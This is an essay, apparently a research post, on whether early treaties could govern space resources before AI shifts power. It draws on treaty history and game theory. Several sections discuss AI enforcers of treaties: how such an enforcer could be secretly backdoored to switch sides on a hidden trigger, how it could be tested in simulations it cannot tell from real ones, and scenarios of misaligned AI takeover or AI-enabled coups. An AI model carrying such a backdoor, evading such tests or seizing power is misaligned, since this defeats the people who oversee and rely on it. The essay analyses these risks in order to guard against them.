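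The United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined the Moon Agreement. In the United States, the L-5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts, led the opposition. Dennis O'Brien explains in The Space Review's *Beyond UNISPACE* that they objected because the agreement made no provision for private settlements. O'Brien thinks it could still work if members filled in the missing rules, and points out that it already allows for private companies. After Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, the agreement had only 17 members, none of which can launch people into space.

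Rules for the deep sea developed similarly at first. In the 1960s, mining engineers began to publicize the potato-sized lumps of metal ore that cover parts of the ocean floor. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favor.

Governments then spent nine years working out what that meant. Under the resulting 1982 convention, a company that wanted to mine had to survey an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. A new International Seabed Authority would then reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. The convention also limited production and required companies to sell their technology to the Authority's enterprise on commercial terms. By this time, several consortia had brought up test loads of ore, with American companies among the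 leaders, and President Reagan refused to sign the convention.

In 1994, governments removed the production limits and compulsory technology sales, and offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council. President Clinton signed the revised terms, but the Senate has never approved them. Because the revised terms kept the reserved areas, they are a rare example of a detailed sharing agreement that most countries accepted before production began.

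The 1994 terms also contain an if-then clause. If a member intends to apply for permission to mine, it can give the Authority two years to finish its mining regulations. Nauru did this in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under an American law from 1980. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had worked through the Authority, applied within a week through its American subsidiary. The Authority and China objected that no country may license such mining on its own.

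For more than 40 years, mining companies stayed out of the deep sea mainly because they could not make a profit there. As soon as the US government decided it needed the metals, it turned to its own law. This broke no treaty promise, because the US had never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it meant the treaty's rules did not bind one of the states most able to ignore them.

Advocates of early space governance can reasonably reply that by 1982 it was too late, because American officials already knew that their companies were ahead and so were not bargaining behind a veil of ignorance. The case counts more against Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that governments could agree on general principles now and leave their interpretation for later. Nobody voted against the principle of common heritage in 1970, but the United States withdrew its support when it saw what the principle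 would require.

### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is probably the most encouraging case, because states stopped short of deploying a weapon they could have had within a few years. It forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several armies were working on such lasers, and a Chinese company was already advertising one at arms fairs. The US government had opposed a ban but changed its position in 1995, and the Army canceled a rifle-mounted laser that could have damaged eyesight. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined.

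The countries that banned blinding laser weapons gave up little. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person with a rifle instead, and every army had reason to fear that many of its own soldiers would be blinded. The ban also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily and lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs, even if they sometimes blind people by accident.

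Governments added the laser ban to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the same treaty, they have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On November 21, 2026, the members agreed that a group of experts should draft rules in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether the rules would be binding.

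The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding agreement. But decisions require consensus among 128 members, so a few can block an agreement. The United States prefers voluntary standards, and Russia argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

Both cases involved the same treaty and consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why one took so much longer. Timing is probably part of the reason. By the time talks on autonomous weapons began, some air defense systems could already attack targets without a human choosing each one, and several armies were investing heavily in more autonomy. But autonomous weapons are also far more useful than blinding lasers and much harder to define. Even an earlier start might have produced a treaty that exempted most of the weapons armies now want.

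Countries sometimes agree to limit a technology after they have built it. The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons under the START treaties, decades after building them. 80,000 Hours cites these treaties as evidence that disarmament agreements can work. Both countries could count each other's missiles and knew what they were giving up, which is impossible with machines that nobody has designed.

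### What statistical studies can add

The largest statistical review of treaties suggests that most don't work. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarizes the review, which they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The review covered 224 studies and statistically analyzed the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labor, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties to gain approval and face few consequences for ignoring them.

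Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, while provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Treaties also seemed to work less well when more countries negotiated them, possibly because each compromise weakens the text. That is discouraging for COPUOS, which had 28 members when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty and now has more than 100. *The Big Bang of Space Governance* (Tepper, 2019) finds that the main space institutions made good progress until the mid-1970s and have largely stagnated since. It recommends leaving each issue to a separate, smaller forum of experts and the organizations directly involved.

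These results are only a rough guide to early agreements. A study of a treaty's effects usually compares members with non-members, or the same countries before and after they joined. If nobody puts nuclear weapons on the seabed, both sides of the comparison are zero and the study finds no effect, whether or not the treaty prevented anything. The review also left out treaties between two countries, so it excluded most nuclear arms control between the superpowers.

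Studies of treaties that countries do break have a different problem, which is that governments prefer to sign treaties they already intend to follow. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that this explained much of the apparent success of a set of international monetary rules. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that the bias is real but disputes von Stein's method, and adds that a treaty can still influence countries that were likely to comply anyway. That seems right, but the debate concerned commitments that governments could keep or break at the time, so nobody can run the same test on an agreement about asteroids.

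The success of trade treaties suggests how to design a better agreement on space resources. A country that breaks a trade treaty may lose access to other members' markets, so it has a continuing reason to comply. An agreement that supplied members with energy or materials every year could work in a similar way, as long as each member needed something from the others.

Early agreements may also be easier to sign because verification is less of an obstacle. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they make the inspected country less secure. Before a weapon exists, inspectors have no secrets to expose, so countries can more easily accept inspections in principle. The difficulty returns once there is something to inspect. In the Outer Space Treaty, the superpowers agreed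 to open their future Moon bases to visitors, but not the satellites they already had in orbit.

### What the record can predict

Members have obeyed nearly all of these agreements, but a high rate of obedience is what we would expect to see even if treaties never restrained anyone. Suppose governments consider 100 possible bans. In 80 cases nobody will ever want to do the forbidden thing, and in the other 20 a major power eventually will. If governments can partly foresee which is which, they might sign 90 percent of the harmless bans and 20 percent of the tempting ones:

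0.9 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 72 + 4 = 76 treaties

Even if states break all four tempting bans, 72 of the 76 treaties, or about 95 percent, will hold. If governments can't tell which bans will be tempting to break and sign 90 percent of each kind, they will have 90 treaties, and 80 percent will hold. Signing earlier would therefore produce more treaties that matter, but also more broken ones.

We can judge whether early rules restrain anyone only from the few that restricted something a capable state had reason to do. There are perhaps five: the bans on aerial bombing, military activity in Antarctica, orbital nuclear weapons and blinding lasers, and the deep-seabed mining rules. Only the Antarctic and laser bans clearly held, and states gave up little by complying with them. Two successes in five cases give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 85 percent for the true success rate. Even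 that wide range assumes that the five cases are representative of future agreements, which they surely aren't.

If the advocates are right about the stakes, a rule on space resources would be far more tempting to break than any of these treaties. The high stakes that make the problem important are therefore also a reason to distrust the reassuring historical record.

The record is a better guide to what governments would agree to. Governments have repeatedly banned activities that nobody had planned while protecting the submarines, satellites and lasers they already used. They have also accepted broad principles of sharing more readily than specific obligations. A rule that no country may capture more than a millionth of the Sun's output without wider consent might be fairly easy to negotiate, because no government or company is close to capturing that much. Rules on ice at the Moon's south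 pole would be much harder to negotiate, since both the United States and China plan to build bases there.

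## Whether early rules could bind actors made powerful by AI

Suppose governments agree that no country may capture more than a millionth of the Sun's output without wider consent. Twenty years later, AI has made one of them far stronger than the rest, and it wants more. A rule might still bind that country in four senses:

- Legal duty: breaking the rule would be unlawful, whether or not anything happened to the violator.
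- Self-interest: breaking it would cost the country more than it gained, for example in lost trade.
- Outside enforcement: other countries could punish or stop the violator, and would.
- Technical constraint: the country's own machines would refuse to do what the rule forbids.

A country that outgrows all others through AI would still be legally bound by early space rules, but legal duty alone would not make it comply. Self-interest and outside enforcement would also be weaker reasons to comply, because the country would need other countries' trade less and have less to fear from their armies. A technical constraint might still work, as long as the country couldn't remove it.

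### The case that a winner would ignore the rules

A member can easily leave the Outer Space Treaty, because Article XVI requires only a year's written notice (United Nations, 2002). Other members also can't impose stricter rules on a member that rejects them, because under Article XV an amendment applies only to the states that accept it.

The one-year notice period would give rivals some protection if the departing country waited it out. But if that country's space industry could double every month, waiting might mean giving up about 4,000-fold growth. Faster potential growth would make the notice period more useful to everyone else, but it would also make the leader less likely to respect it.

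A country could also break the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023), no legal system exists in which one claimant could bring a case against another for violating its territorial rights in space. A UN University brief by Mahns likewise says the treaty lacks the enforcement mechanisms needed to deal with unregulated resource extraction.

Better courts and a stricter exit clause would not solve the commitment problem. In 1995 James Fearon listed three reasons why rational states might fight even though fighting is wasteful. One was that a state may be unable to make a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe it will keep even when doing so is against its interests. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem, because the side gaining strength can't convincingly promise not to use it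 later.

Consider an example with two periods. In the first, two countries have 100 units of resources between them. In the second, space industry raises the total to 10,000, and the leader can take everything at a cost of 500. They have signed a treaty that gives the leader 80 percent and the follower 20 percent. In the second period, the leader gets 8,000 units if it keeps its promise and 10,000 − 500 = 9,500 if it breaks it. A leader that cares only about its own resources will therefore break it. Such a leader keeps a promise to share a fraction q only if

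q × V ≤ C

where V is the total and C is the cost of taking everything. Here it would keep a promise to share up to 5 percent. If the total were 10 million units and the cost were still 500, it would share no more than 0.005 percent.

The follower can anticipate this. Suppose it could start a war in the first period in which each side would lose 300 units and the follower would have a 20 percent chance of ending up with everything. The war would be worth 0.2 × 10,000 − 300 = 1,700 units to the follower and 7,700 to the leader. Both would do better if the treaty held, with 2,000 and 8,000 units respectively. But the follower knows the leader won't willingly give up more than 500 in the second period. Even if the leader handed over all 100 units available today, the follower would get only 600, so it fights. A more cautious follower, which valued resources by their square root, would accept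 the broken treaty because it would prefer a certain 500 units to a 20 percent chance of 9,700.

AI could make the problem worse than in earlier shifts of power. Past rulers needed foreign goods, taxpayers, and soldiers who would obey them. A country with automated factories and an automated army would need these much less, so several restraints could fail at once. Even people who plan treaties for this period may not expect them to last. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI development, but a commenter on the plan notes that the project expects the agreement to fall apart eventually.

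The skeptics' argument is strong, but it assumes that the leader loses a fixed amount by breaking a promise and never has enough. In the example, breaking the treaty makes the leader only 19 percent richer. A government that already had more than it could use might not risk much for a gain of that size. Most replies to the skeptics are proposals to make the leader lose more by breaking a promise, or to make breaking it impossible.

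### Acting while a violator can still be stopped

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a clear rule could prompt other countries to intervene against a violator before it becomes too powerful for them to stop. The table shows how many times larger the violator's space industry would become before other countries responded.

| Time before others respond | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
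|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| One year | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

A clear rule would spare governments time they might otherwise spend arguing about whether anyone had broken it. Current law leaves room for such arguments. The Stimson Center, a think tank, disputes the Artemis Accords' position on mining because extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, and it thinks the Outer Space Treaty rules these out. The accords also don't bind China and Russia, and the Stimson Center says such an arrangement "doesn't work if only your friends stop at red lights". A numerical limit on captured sunlight would be much harder to dispute, and telescopes could check compliance unless the violator hid its collectors.

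Governments would still have to decide to act, which might mean threatening a nuclear power over machines that had not yet harmed anyone. Each government would be tempted to wait. A six-month delay would matter little if the violator's industry doubled every year, but it could be decisive if the industry doubled every month.

### Rules as focal points and defaults

Countries may also need to act together to stop a violator. Suppose it takes at least three of five powers, and any smaller group would fail and suffer for trying. Each power will then act only if it expects at least two others to join it. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. A limit that governments wrote down years earlier could be a focal point for these powers. Each could use it to judge when the others were likely to act,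 even if none of them felt any duty to obey it.

Early rules might also shape later negotiations. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that even some public discussion of large-scale uses of space could set defaults for when countries and companies negotiate. That seems plausible, but sharing would have to compete with an older, simpler default, "first come, first served", which suits whoever is ahead. Vague defaults are also easy to drop, as the United States showed with the principle of common heritage for the deep seabed.

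### Restraint from inside the government

Many people in a winning country might want it to keep its promises. Legislators can write a treaty's terms into domestic law, courts can rule against a president or company that ignores them, and officials can refuse unlawful orders. But Stefan Torges warns, in an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, that once AI systems do the work of officials and troops, no person may be in a position to refuse such orders.

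AI systems that refused to break the law could take over this role. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that an AI that simply does what its owner wants will have reasons to break the law, which makes promises about the future harder to believe. For example, two leading nations might agree not to race and to split the economic gains, but each would worry that the other's AI would help its owner cheat. MacAskill recommends requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. He also wants governments to buy military AI from several providers and have more than one branch of government oversee it.

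However, Article XVI lets a country leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice. If a president lawfully withdrew and then kept everything, a law-abiding AI would have no reason to object. Congress could make withdrawal harder by passing a law like the one from 2023 that bars presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new act of Congress. But a later Congress could repeal the space law, and whoever controlled the AI's training could change what it refused to do.

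Domestic law also restrains some governments less than others. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so writing a Chinese promise into Chinese law would add little to its credibility.

### Treaties that AI enforces

States could instead build a treaty's limits into the AI agents that do the work. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out a state's instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. If such agents ran a country's mines, rockets and factories, they would refuse to help it break a sharing agreement. The paper argues that this could ease three problems with treaties on advanced AI: inspections that expose secrets, promises of future benefits that are hard to enforce, and AI agents that exploit loopholes. A treaty for such agents would need precise terms that they can measure, such as "20 percent of the energy collected each year" rather than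 "equitable sharing."

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two countries. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how rivals might design an AI whose goals are a compromise between their own, then give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. This would address the commitment problem. In the two-period example, the leader would keep its 20 percent promise if the AI raised the cost of taking everything to more than 2,000 units, up from 500.

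Both sides would have to trust the AI enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running copies of it through simulated crises, including some it can't distinguish from real ones, and examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Several copies could also judge the same question and follow the majority, which would reduce random errors.

Testers can't produce every situation in which an AI enforcing a treaty might misbehave. For example, multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result is very hard. One country could secretly train the AI to change sides whenever it saw a particular pair of primes, and the other country's tests would almost certainly never include them. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the AI more closely whenever it meets a kind of input that testers couldn't have produced, and developing better tools for reading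 its internal computations. They think developers willing to make large sacrifices could probably make AI transparent enough eventually, but that may not be soon enough for a treaty.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies the idea to the United States and China. Both countries would agree on the duties of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and check how its developers trained it. The ASI would then prevent wars and block premature claims to space. The essay compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which other powers gave England the rest of the Milky Way in exchange for parts of Canada. The signatories would have had no idea how much they were giving up.

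One reader of the essay doubts that a lack of technology is what keeps countries from making strong commitments. Countries can already threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who breaks a rule, and this reader thinks they make few such commitments because they don't know what they want to commit to. Powerful states have also rarely deferred to impartial judges. Another reader points out that the possibility of war shapes what countries will accept in negotiations. If an AI prevented war, they would need some other fallback when talks failed. Existing property rights could provide one on Earth, but nobody owns the resources of space. Governments might therefore have to settle who gets what in space, a question they had hoped to postpone, before they switched on the AI enforcer.

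Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that AI 2040's verification system may help governments learn what is happening but does not solve the commitment problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would leave decisions to a majority of nations weighted by bargaining power, so transparency would mainly help strong countries use force with better information. Both objections are convincing against a plan that relies on inspections alone. An enforcer with its own weapons would answer them, but governments would be much more reluctant to accept one than to accept inspections.

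Timing may be the greatest difficulty, because the enforcer has to be ready before either country is strong enough to refuse it. Finnveden and colleagues say that AI with the right stabilizing features might take more time to develop after human-level AI arrives, and one country could pull far ahead in the meantime. An early treaty could require both countries to build the enforcer together, but the leader might break that promise too.

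### An enforcer on every interstellar probe

Enforcement is even harder between stars. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), Delaney and Taylor cite an observation that historical empires could hold together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. They therefore propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would:

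1. keep a decisive strategic advantage within the new colony, partly by monitoring its industry and any new superintelligent AI
2. stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, endangering the rest of the universe or creating suffering on an enormous scale
3. put a copy of itself on every probe the colony sent out
4. accept changes to its rules from legitimate authorities.

The colonists would otherwise govern themselves. They could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people around other stars. Forethought's newsletter version adds that very slow probes, or probes without self-replicating machinery, might not need a nightwatchman. But the first probe that could win a race for territory would need one, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up.

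The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Delaney and Taylor discuss the danger of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. They cite an estimate that there is a roughly 25 percent chance that someone with the most advanced technology possible could trigger it deliberately. If so, one failure anywhere could be catastrophic. The galaxies within reach contain about 10²¹ stars. If people settled all of them and nightwatchmen failed at only one star in a trillion, they would still fail at a billion stars.

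If every nightwatchman had the same design, they could all share the same error. Suppose any design has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

but each flaw affects only a hundredth of the colonies. Using many designs would therefore limit the damage from a nightwatchman that oppressed its colony, but it would make a disaster like vacuum decay more likely, because one failure could be enough.

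The nightwatchmen might also need to watch every large industrial facility in every settled system. Delaney and Taylor say nobody should trust any present government with such power, since surveillance that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. They would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Even writing those rules would be difficult. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's space supplement as saying that advanced AI might have to reflect at length to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

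A reader of Forethought's proposal would rather experiment inside the solar system first. People would receive ten times more resources at each step and study what went wrong before taking the next. The reader counts about seven further steps before people reached their full shares of a Dyson swarm. This would let people test enforcers where the enforcers could still be replaced.

However, somebody would have to stop probes from leaving the solar system without a nightwatchman. The proposal could keep an agreement in force across the galaxy only after whoever controlled launches had accepted it, and a first mover might refuse.

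### Property rights without a treaty

The economist Alexander Salter thinks people can have secure property in space without a new treaty. In *Space's Hardest Problems*, he points out that merchants developed working commercial law across Europe long before modern nation-states existed, and that international traders now settle billion-dollar disputes through private arbitration. He therefore thinks a ban on national claims doesn't rule out self-enforcing property rights, which can work when each owner gains more from respecting other people's claims than from seizing what they have.

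Suppose a mining company could seize $10 billion worth of a rival's ore but would lose trade worth $1 billion a year as a result. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that trade is worth $20 billion today, so the company would leave the ore alone. But if robots let the company make most of what it used to buy, the trade might be worth only $400 million a year, or $8 billion today, and seizing the ore would be profitable.

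Governments also help private arbitration, because courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' decisions under a 1958 convention. Property claims can be hard to settle even with a government in charge. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* describes the Oklahoma land rush, where some settlers claimed land before the official start. The local land office had recorded about 5,000 contested claims by 1892. The government usually canceled the early claims, but many of these settlers used the land's resources or sold their claims at a profit while the cases dragged on.

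Salter accepts that markets alone won't always be enough and that international rivalry will play a major role in space. His argument applies best where many companies expect to keep trading with one another. It gives little reason to expect that rules would restrain a first mover that no longer needs to trade.

### Three scenarios

How well each reply works depends on who holds power when somebody tests the rule.

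| Source of restraint | Several powers of similar strength | One state far ahead | A misaligned AI or small group in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries enforce a clear rule | Strong if they respond quickly | Weak once the lead is decisive | Useful only before the takeover |
| Focal points and defaults | Help countries act together | May influence what the leader considers fair | Little effect |
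| Domestic law and law-abiding AI | Make promises easier to believe | Possibly the main restraint left | Could stop a small group early, but not a misaligned AI |
| A treaty that AI enforces | Possible if both sides can check the AI | Works only if it was ready in time | Works only if the enforcer is trustworthy and stronger |
| Trade and reputation | Strong while countries need one another | Weak if the leader can supply itself | Depends on what people can still offer |

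Early rules are most likely to hold among several powers of similar strength. Suppose two countries each gain 50 units a year from an agreement. If one cheats, it gets 70 units in the first year, but then the other retaliates and both get only 30 a year. The cheater gains 20 units once and loses 20 every year after that, so both countries have good reason to comply. MacAskill makes a similar argument about agreements to slow AI, because he expects spies to discover cheating quickly. But if one year of cheating gave a country a permanent lead, it might get 70 units every year, and the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

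Whether early rules could bind a state that is far ahead depends on the size of its lead. A reader of Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* thinks that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first has a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AI has already determined who gets one. But if rivals could recover from a first mover's lead, as Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse expect, they would keep some power to enforce a deal. In the two-period example, a follower would get its promised 20 percent if it could make the leader lose 2,500 units for taking everything. If the lead were decisive, the follower would have to rely on the leader's institutions and on any limits people had already built into the leader's machines.

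A small group that wants to seize power with AI needs the AI to obey it, so an AI trained to refuse illegal orders could stop the group at the start. If the AI itself is misaligned, that training has already failed, and an AI built with the same methods to enforce a treaty might be misaligned too. *On owning galaxies* argues that many of the goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to wipe people out, which would make their property claims worthless. A reader of *On owning galaxies* agrees that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, but thinks property rights could survive if AI keeps following its developer's specification.

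Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest restraining AI through self-interest. In their game-theoretic models, people and AI systems under today's law could each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging to both. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, which would give them something to lose. Their proposal resembles Salter's argument about merchants and has the same weakness. An AI that depended on people for chips and electricity might keep its agreements, but one that could run its own factories on asteroids would have much less reason to.

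## Settling the rules now, delaying expansion, or leaving the question for later

Nobody yet knows the best way to use a solar system, so even a rule that every country obeyed could be a bad one. Governments therefore have to choose how much to decide now. Their four main options differ in which questions they leave open.

| Option | What governments settle now | What they leave open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
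| Allocation | Who gets what | How owners use their share | The United States gets 80 percent of captured energy and China 20 percent |
| Moratorium | That nobody expands past some limit for a time | Who gets the resources afterward | No probes leave for other stars before 2100 |
| Procedure | Who will decide, and by what vote | The decision itself | Two-thirds of states must approve each mission |
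| Deferral | Nothing | Everything | Governments wait until advanced AI can advise them |

Many advocates of early action want a moratorium or a procedure. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes delay and admits he has no good answers about how to divide the resources. "Early action" therefore often means an early agreement to wait. The main exception is a sharing agreement between the United States and China, since a promise of 20 percent of future output is an allocation even if it doesn't specify which resources each side gets.

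### The case for leaving it to advanced AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse present the best argument for deferral in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in order to answer it. The argument is that large-scale expansion into space will probably come after superintelligence. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, making any rules already made for space irrelevant, while an aligned one could design better rules than today's diplomats could. It concludes that in either case people should work on aligning AI and leave space until later.

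MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand today can help only the patients who need them before AI speeds up the search. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later.

For space, the argument depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI could be perfectly loyal to a government that asks it how to take the asteroid belt before anyone else does. Two countries with equally wise advisers could still want the same asteroids. Even good advice may go unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty and ideology. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues more broadly that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize how bad they are, so they aren't ready to build very powerful AI at all. People with those flaws might also struggle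 to tell good advice from bad.

### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse think leaving a problem for later fails if the problem arrives before AI can help with it, or if the chance to solve it disappears first. They give three reasons why the chance might disappear: early decisions set precedents, institutions take years to act, and people learn who is going to win.

Large-scale expansion into space probably won't happen before AI can help govern it. An AI that can run an asteroid mine without people should also be able to advise on a treaty, although governments may trust AI to do the mining long before they trust its advice on ownership. The greater danger is that a small group uses less advanced AI to seize control of a government or an AI company. That group would then control the superintelligence that everyone else was counting on to restore the balance of power.

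The argument from precedent is somewhat persuasive. The Outer Space Treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and American regulators have already approved a million satellites through a radio license. But precedents are most likely to last when little is at stake. The United States dropped the principle of common heritage for the deep seabed, and a first mover in space would have far more reason to do the same.

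Whether negotiations would take too long depends on what governments are negotiating. MacAskill expects only a short period, perhaps a few years, between people realizing that widespread settlement is coming and settlement beginning. Governments went from proposing the Outer Space Treaty to signing it in less than nine months, but they took nine years to negotiate the law of the sea. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, though legislatures would still have to approve it. Governments might therefore be able to agree on a one-sentence moratorium at the last moment, but probably not on a detailed allocation.

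The strongest reason not to wait is that nobody yet knows who will win, and no adviser can restore that uncertainty once it is gone. This applies to a moratorium on expansion as well as to an allocation, since a country that is about to win has little reason to delay.

Another problem with a moratorium is that the balance of power on Earth would keep changing while the asteroids stayed untouched, and whoever was strongest when the moratorium ended would have the most say over what came next. Governments could reduce this problem by fixing the voting rules now and leaving the substantive decisions for later. Of the four options, an agreed procedure therefore seems to suit MacAskill and Moorhouse's conditions best, because governments would agree to it while still uncertain who will win, and nobody would need to know yet how to divide a galaxy.

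### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for waiting is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a description of it from the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford. Civilization would spend a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, working out what is ultimately of value before making an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars.

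MacAskill's reason is that people in the past held moral beliefs that now look appalling, and people today probably hold some that will look appalling later. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he concludes that society should place a lot of weight on "moral option value", the benefit of being able to act on better moral views later. A civilization that settled ten billion galaxies according to the values of the 2040s might never be able to correct its mistakes.

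In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) lists the lengths that supporters have suggested for the long reflection. Ord's is the shortest, at centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years. Hanson thinks that preventing irreversible change for so long would be disastrous. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too expensive to reverse. Stopping them all would require much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war does, and Hanson says the result would deserve to be called "world government". People would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

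*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. They might then end the reflection knowing less about what is valuable than if physical progress had continued.

These objections are convincing against a ban on all irreversible change, but less so against a ban only on sending probes to other stars. Under the narrower ban, societies, economies and most technologies could keep changing. An authority would have to monitor launches but could leave people's opinions alone. Its monitoring would have to be very reliable, because a single self-replicating probe might be enough to defeat the ban.

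How well depends on how long the ban has to last. If it has a chance h of failing in any year, the chance that it survives for N years is

(1 − h)^N

A ban with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year has a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million. No human institution has come close to that, so a reflection that long would need something like the AI enforcers discussed earlier, or the powerful world authority that Hanson fears. A pause of a few decades would not need such reliable enforcement.

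Staying in one solar system also leaves everyone exposed to the same disasters. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilization with independent settlements would be much more robust, just as a species outlives its individual members. Supporters of the long reflection answer that people should first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. That is sensible, but the reflection then could not begin until well after the period of rapid AI progress that makes space governance urgent.

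### What a delay would cost

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support

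10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each person lives for a century, delaying expansion by a century means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about lowering existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) than about expanding quickly, even though these numbers seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. By that standard, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

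Ord reached a similar view by estimating how much of the universe moves out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year about three more galaxies, by Ord's estimate, get too far away for anything launched from Earth ever to reach them. That is thousands of stars every second, but the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of everything within reach.

| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
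|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because delaying expansion by a century would lose only one part in 50 million of the reachable universe. If humanity now has a 50 percent chance of using space well, waiting a century is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance above 50.000001 percent.

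Ord's estimate covers only galaxies that move out of reach, while Bostrom counted lives that could have existed during the delay. Both losses are tiny fractions of the total. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so a century is less than a ten-billionth of the time they could support anyone. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a century is about one 50-millionth of its remaining life.

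The calculation supports waiting only if waiting improves the outcome. A delay that gave a dictator time to take over the world would be a mistake, however little was lost by waiting. Ord's figures also depend on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, which is the standard view but not settled.

People who care mainly about those already alive should judge delay differently. Bostrom points out that a person alive today might benefit from space settlement if medicine advanced fast enough to keep them alive until it happened. On this view, speed matters a great deal and has to be weighed against safety, because a century's delay could deprive nearly everyone now living of that chance.

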